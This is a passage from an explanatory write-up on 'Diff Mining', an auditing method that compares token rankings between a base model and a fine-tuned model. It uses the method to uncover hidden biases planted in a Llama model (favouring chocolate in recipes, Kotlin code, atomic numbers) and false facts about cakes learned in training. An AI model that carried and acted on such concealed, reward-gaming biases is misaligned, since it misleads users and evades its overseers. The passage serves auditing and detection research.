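Reasonable settings are 1,000 texts and the first 30 positions of each, which gives 30,000 lists. The two versions must share a tokenizer. Because the method uses only the ranking of tokens at each position, adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the result.

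Counting helps with changes that appear only in some contexts. In the Llama model with 52 hidden biases, forms of "AI" appeared in about 60% of the lists, because all the biases concerned how AI answers are scored. "Kotlin" appeared in 15%, and one of the biases concerns code in that programming language. "Chocolate" appeared in 12.5%, and another bias favours chocolate in recipes even where it doesn't belong.

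The choice of text affects which tokens rank highest. With multilingual text, the top tokens included many colour words, which matched a bias about colour words in Spanish answers. With grade-school mathematics problems, they included "odds", which matched a bias about how to write probabilities.

These tokens are clues to the topic of a change, but an auditor would still have to work out the behaviour. "Aluminum" and "atomic" make sense to someone who knows one bias is to add atomic numbers to answers, but they could suggest many other things. The digit 1 also appeared in 12.7% of the lists, slightly more often than "chocolate", so frequency alone doesn't separate the useful tokens from the rest. A control model like the one Petrowitsch and colleagues trained would show which tokens rise anyway.

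If a model has learned several things, a single list mixes them. Kocher and colleagues also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which groups tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. They arrange the largest increases in a matrix M, with a row for each context and a column for each token, and approximate it as the product WH of two matrices with no negative entries. Each row of H is a group of tokens, and W gives the weight of each group in each context. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and Python comments, the method produced separate groups for baking and for code. Another group contained fragments of words in capitals, probably from the headings of the training documents.

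Diff Mining also worked better than the Activation Difference Lens when ordinary text was mixed into the fine-tuning data. It found more relevant tokens at every mixture tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data, and an agent given those tokens identified the purpose of the fine-tuning more accurately. But this comparison covers only one model and one set of false facts about cakes. It also used the lens with logit-lens decoding, which worked less well than Patchscope in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, so it probably overstates Diff Mining's advantage.

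Diff Mining can't show where a change came from, because the logits combine the effects of every layer. In the toy network, keeping the old head and changing layer 2's output from (0, 3) to (2, 1) would give the same logits as the new head does. Recording the last hidden activations in the same run distinguishes the two cases, because Δh is (2, −2) if layer 2 changed and zero if only the head did. Tracing an inherited difference to particular earlier layers still requires the swaps and transplants described above.
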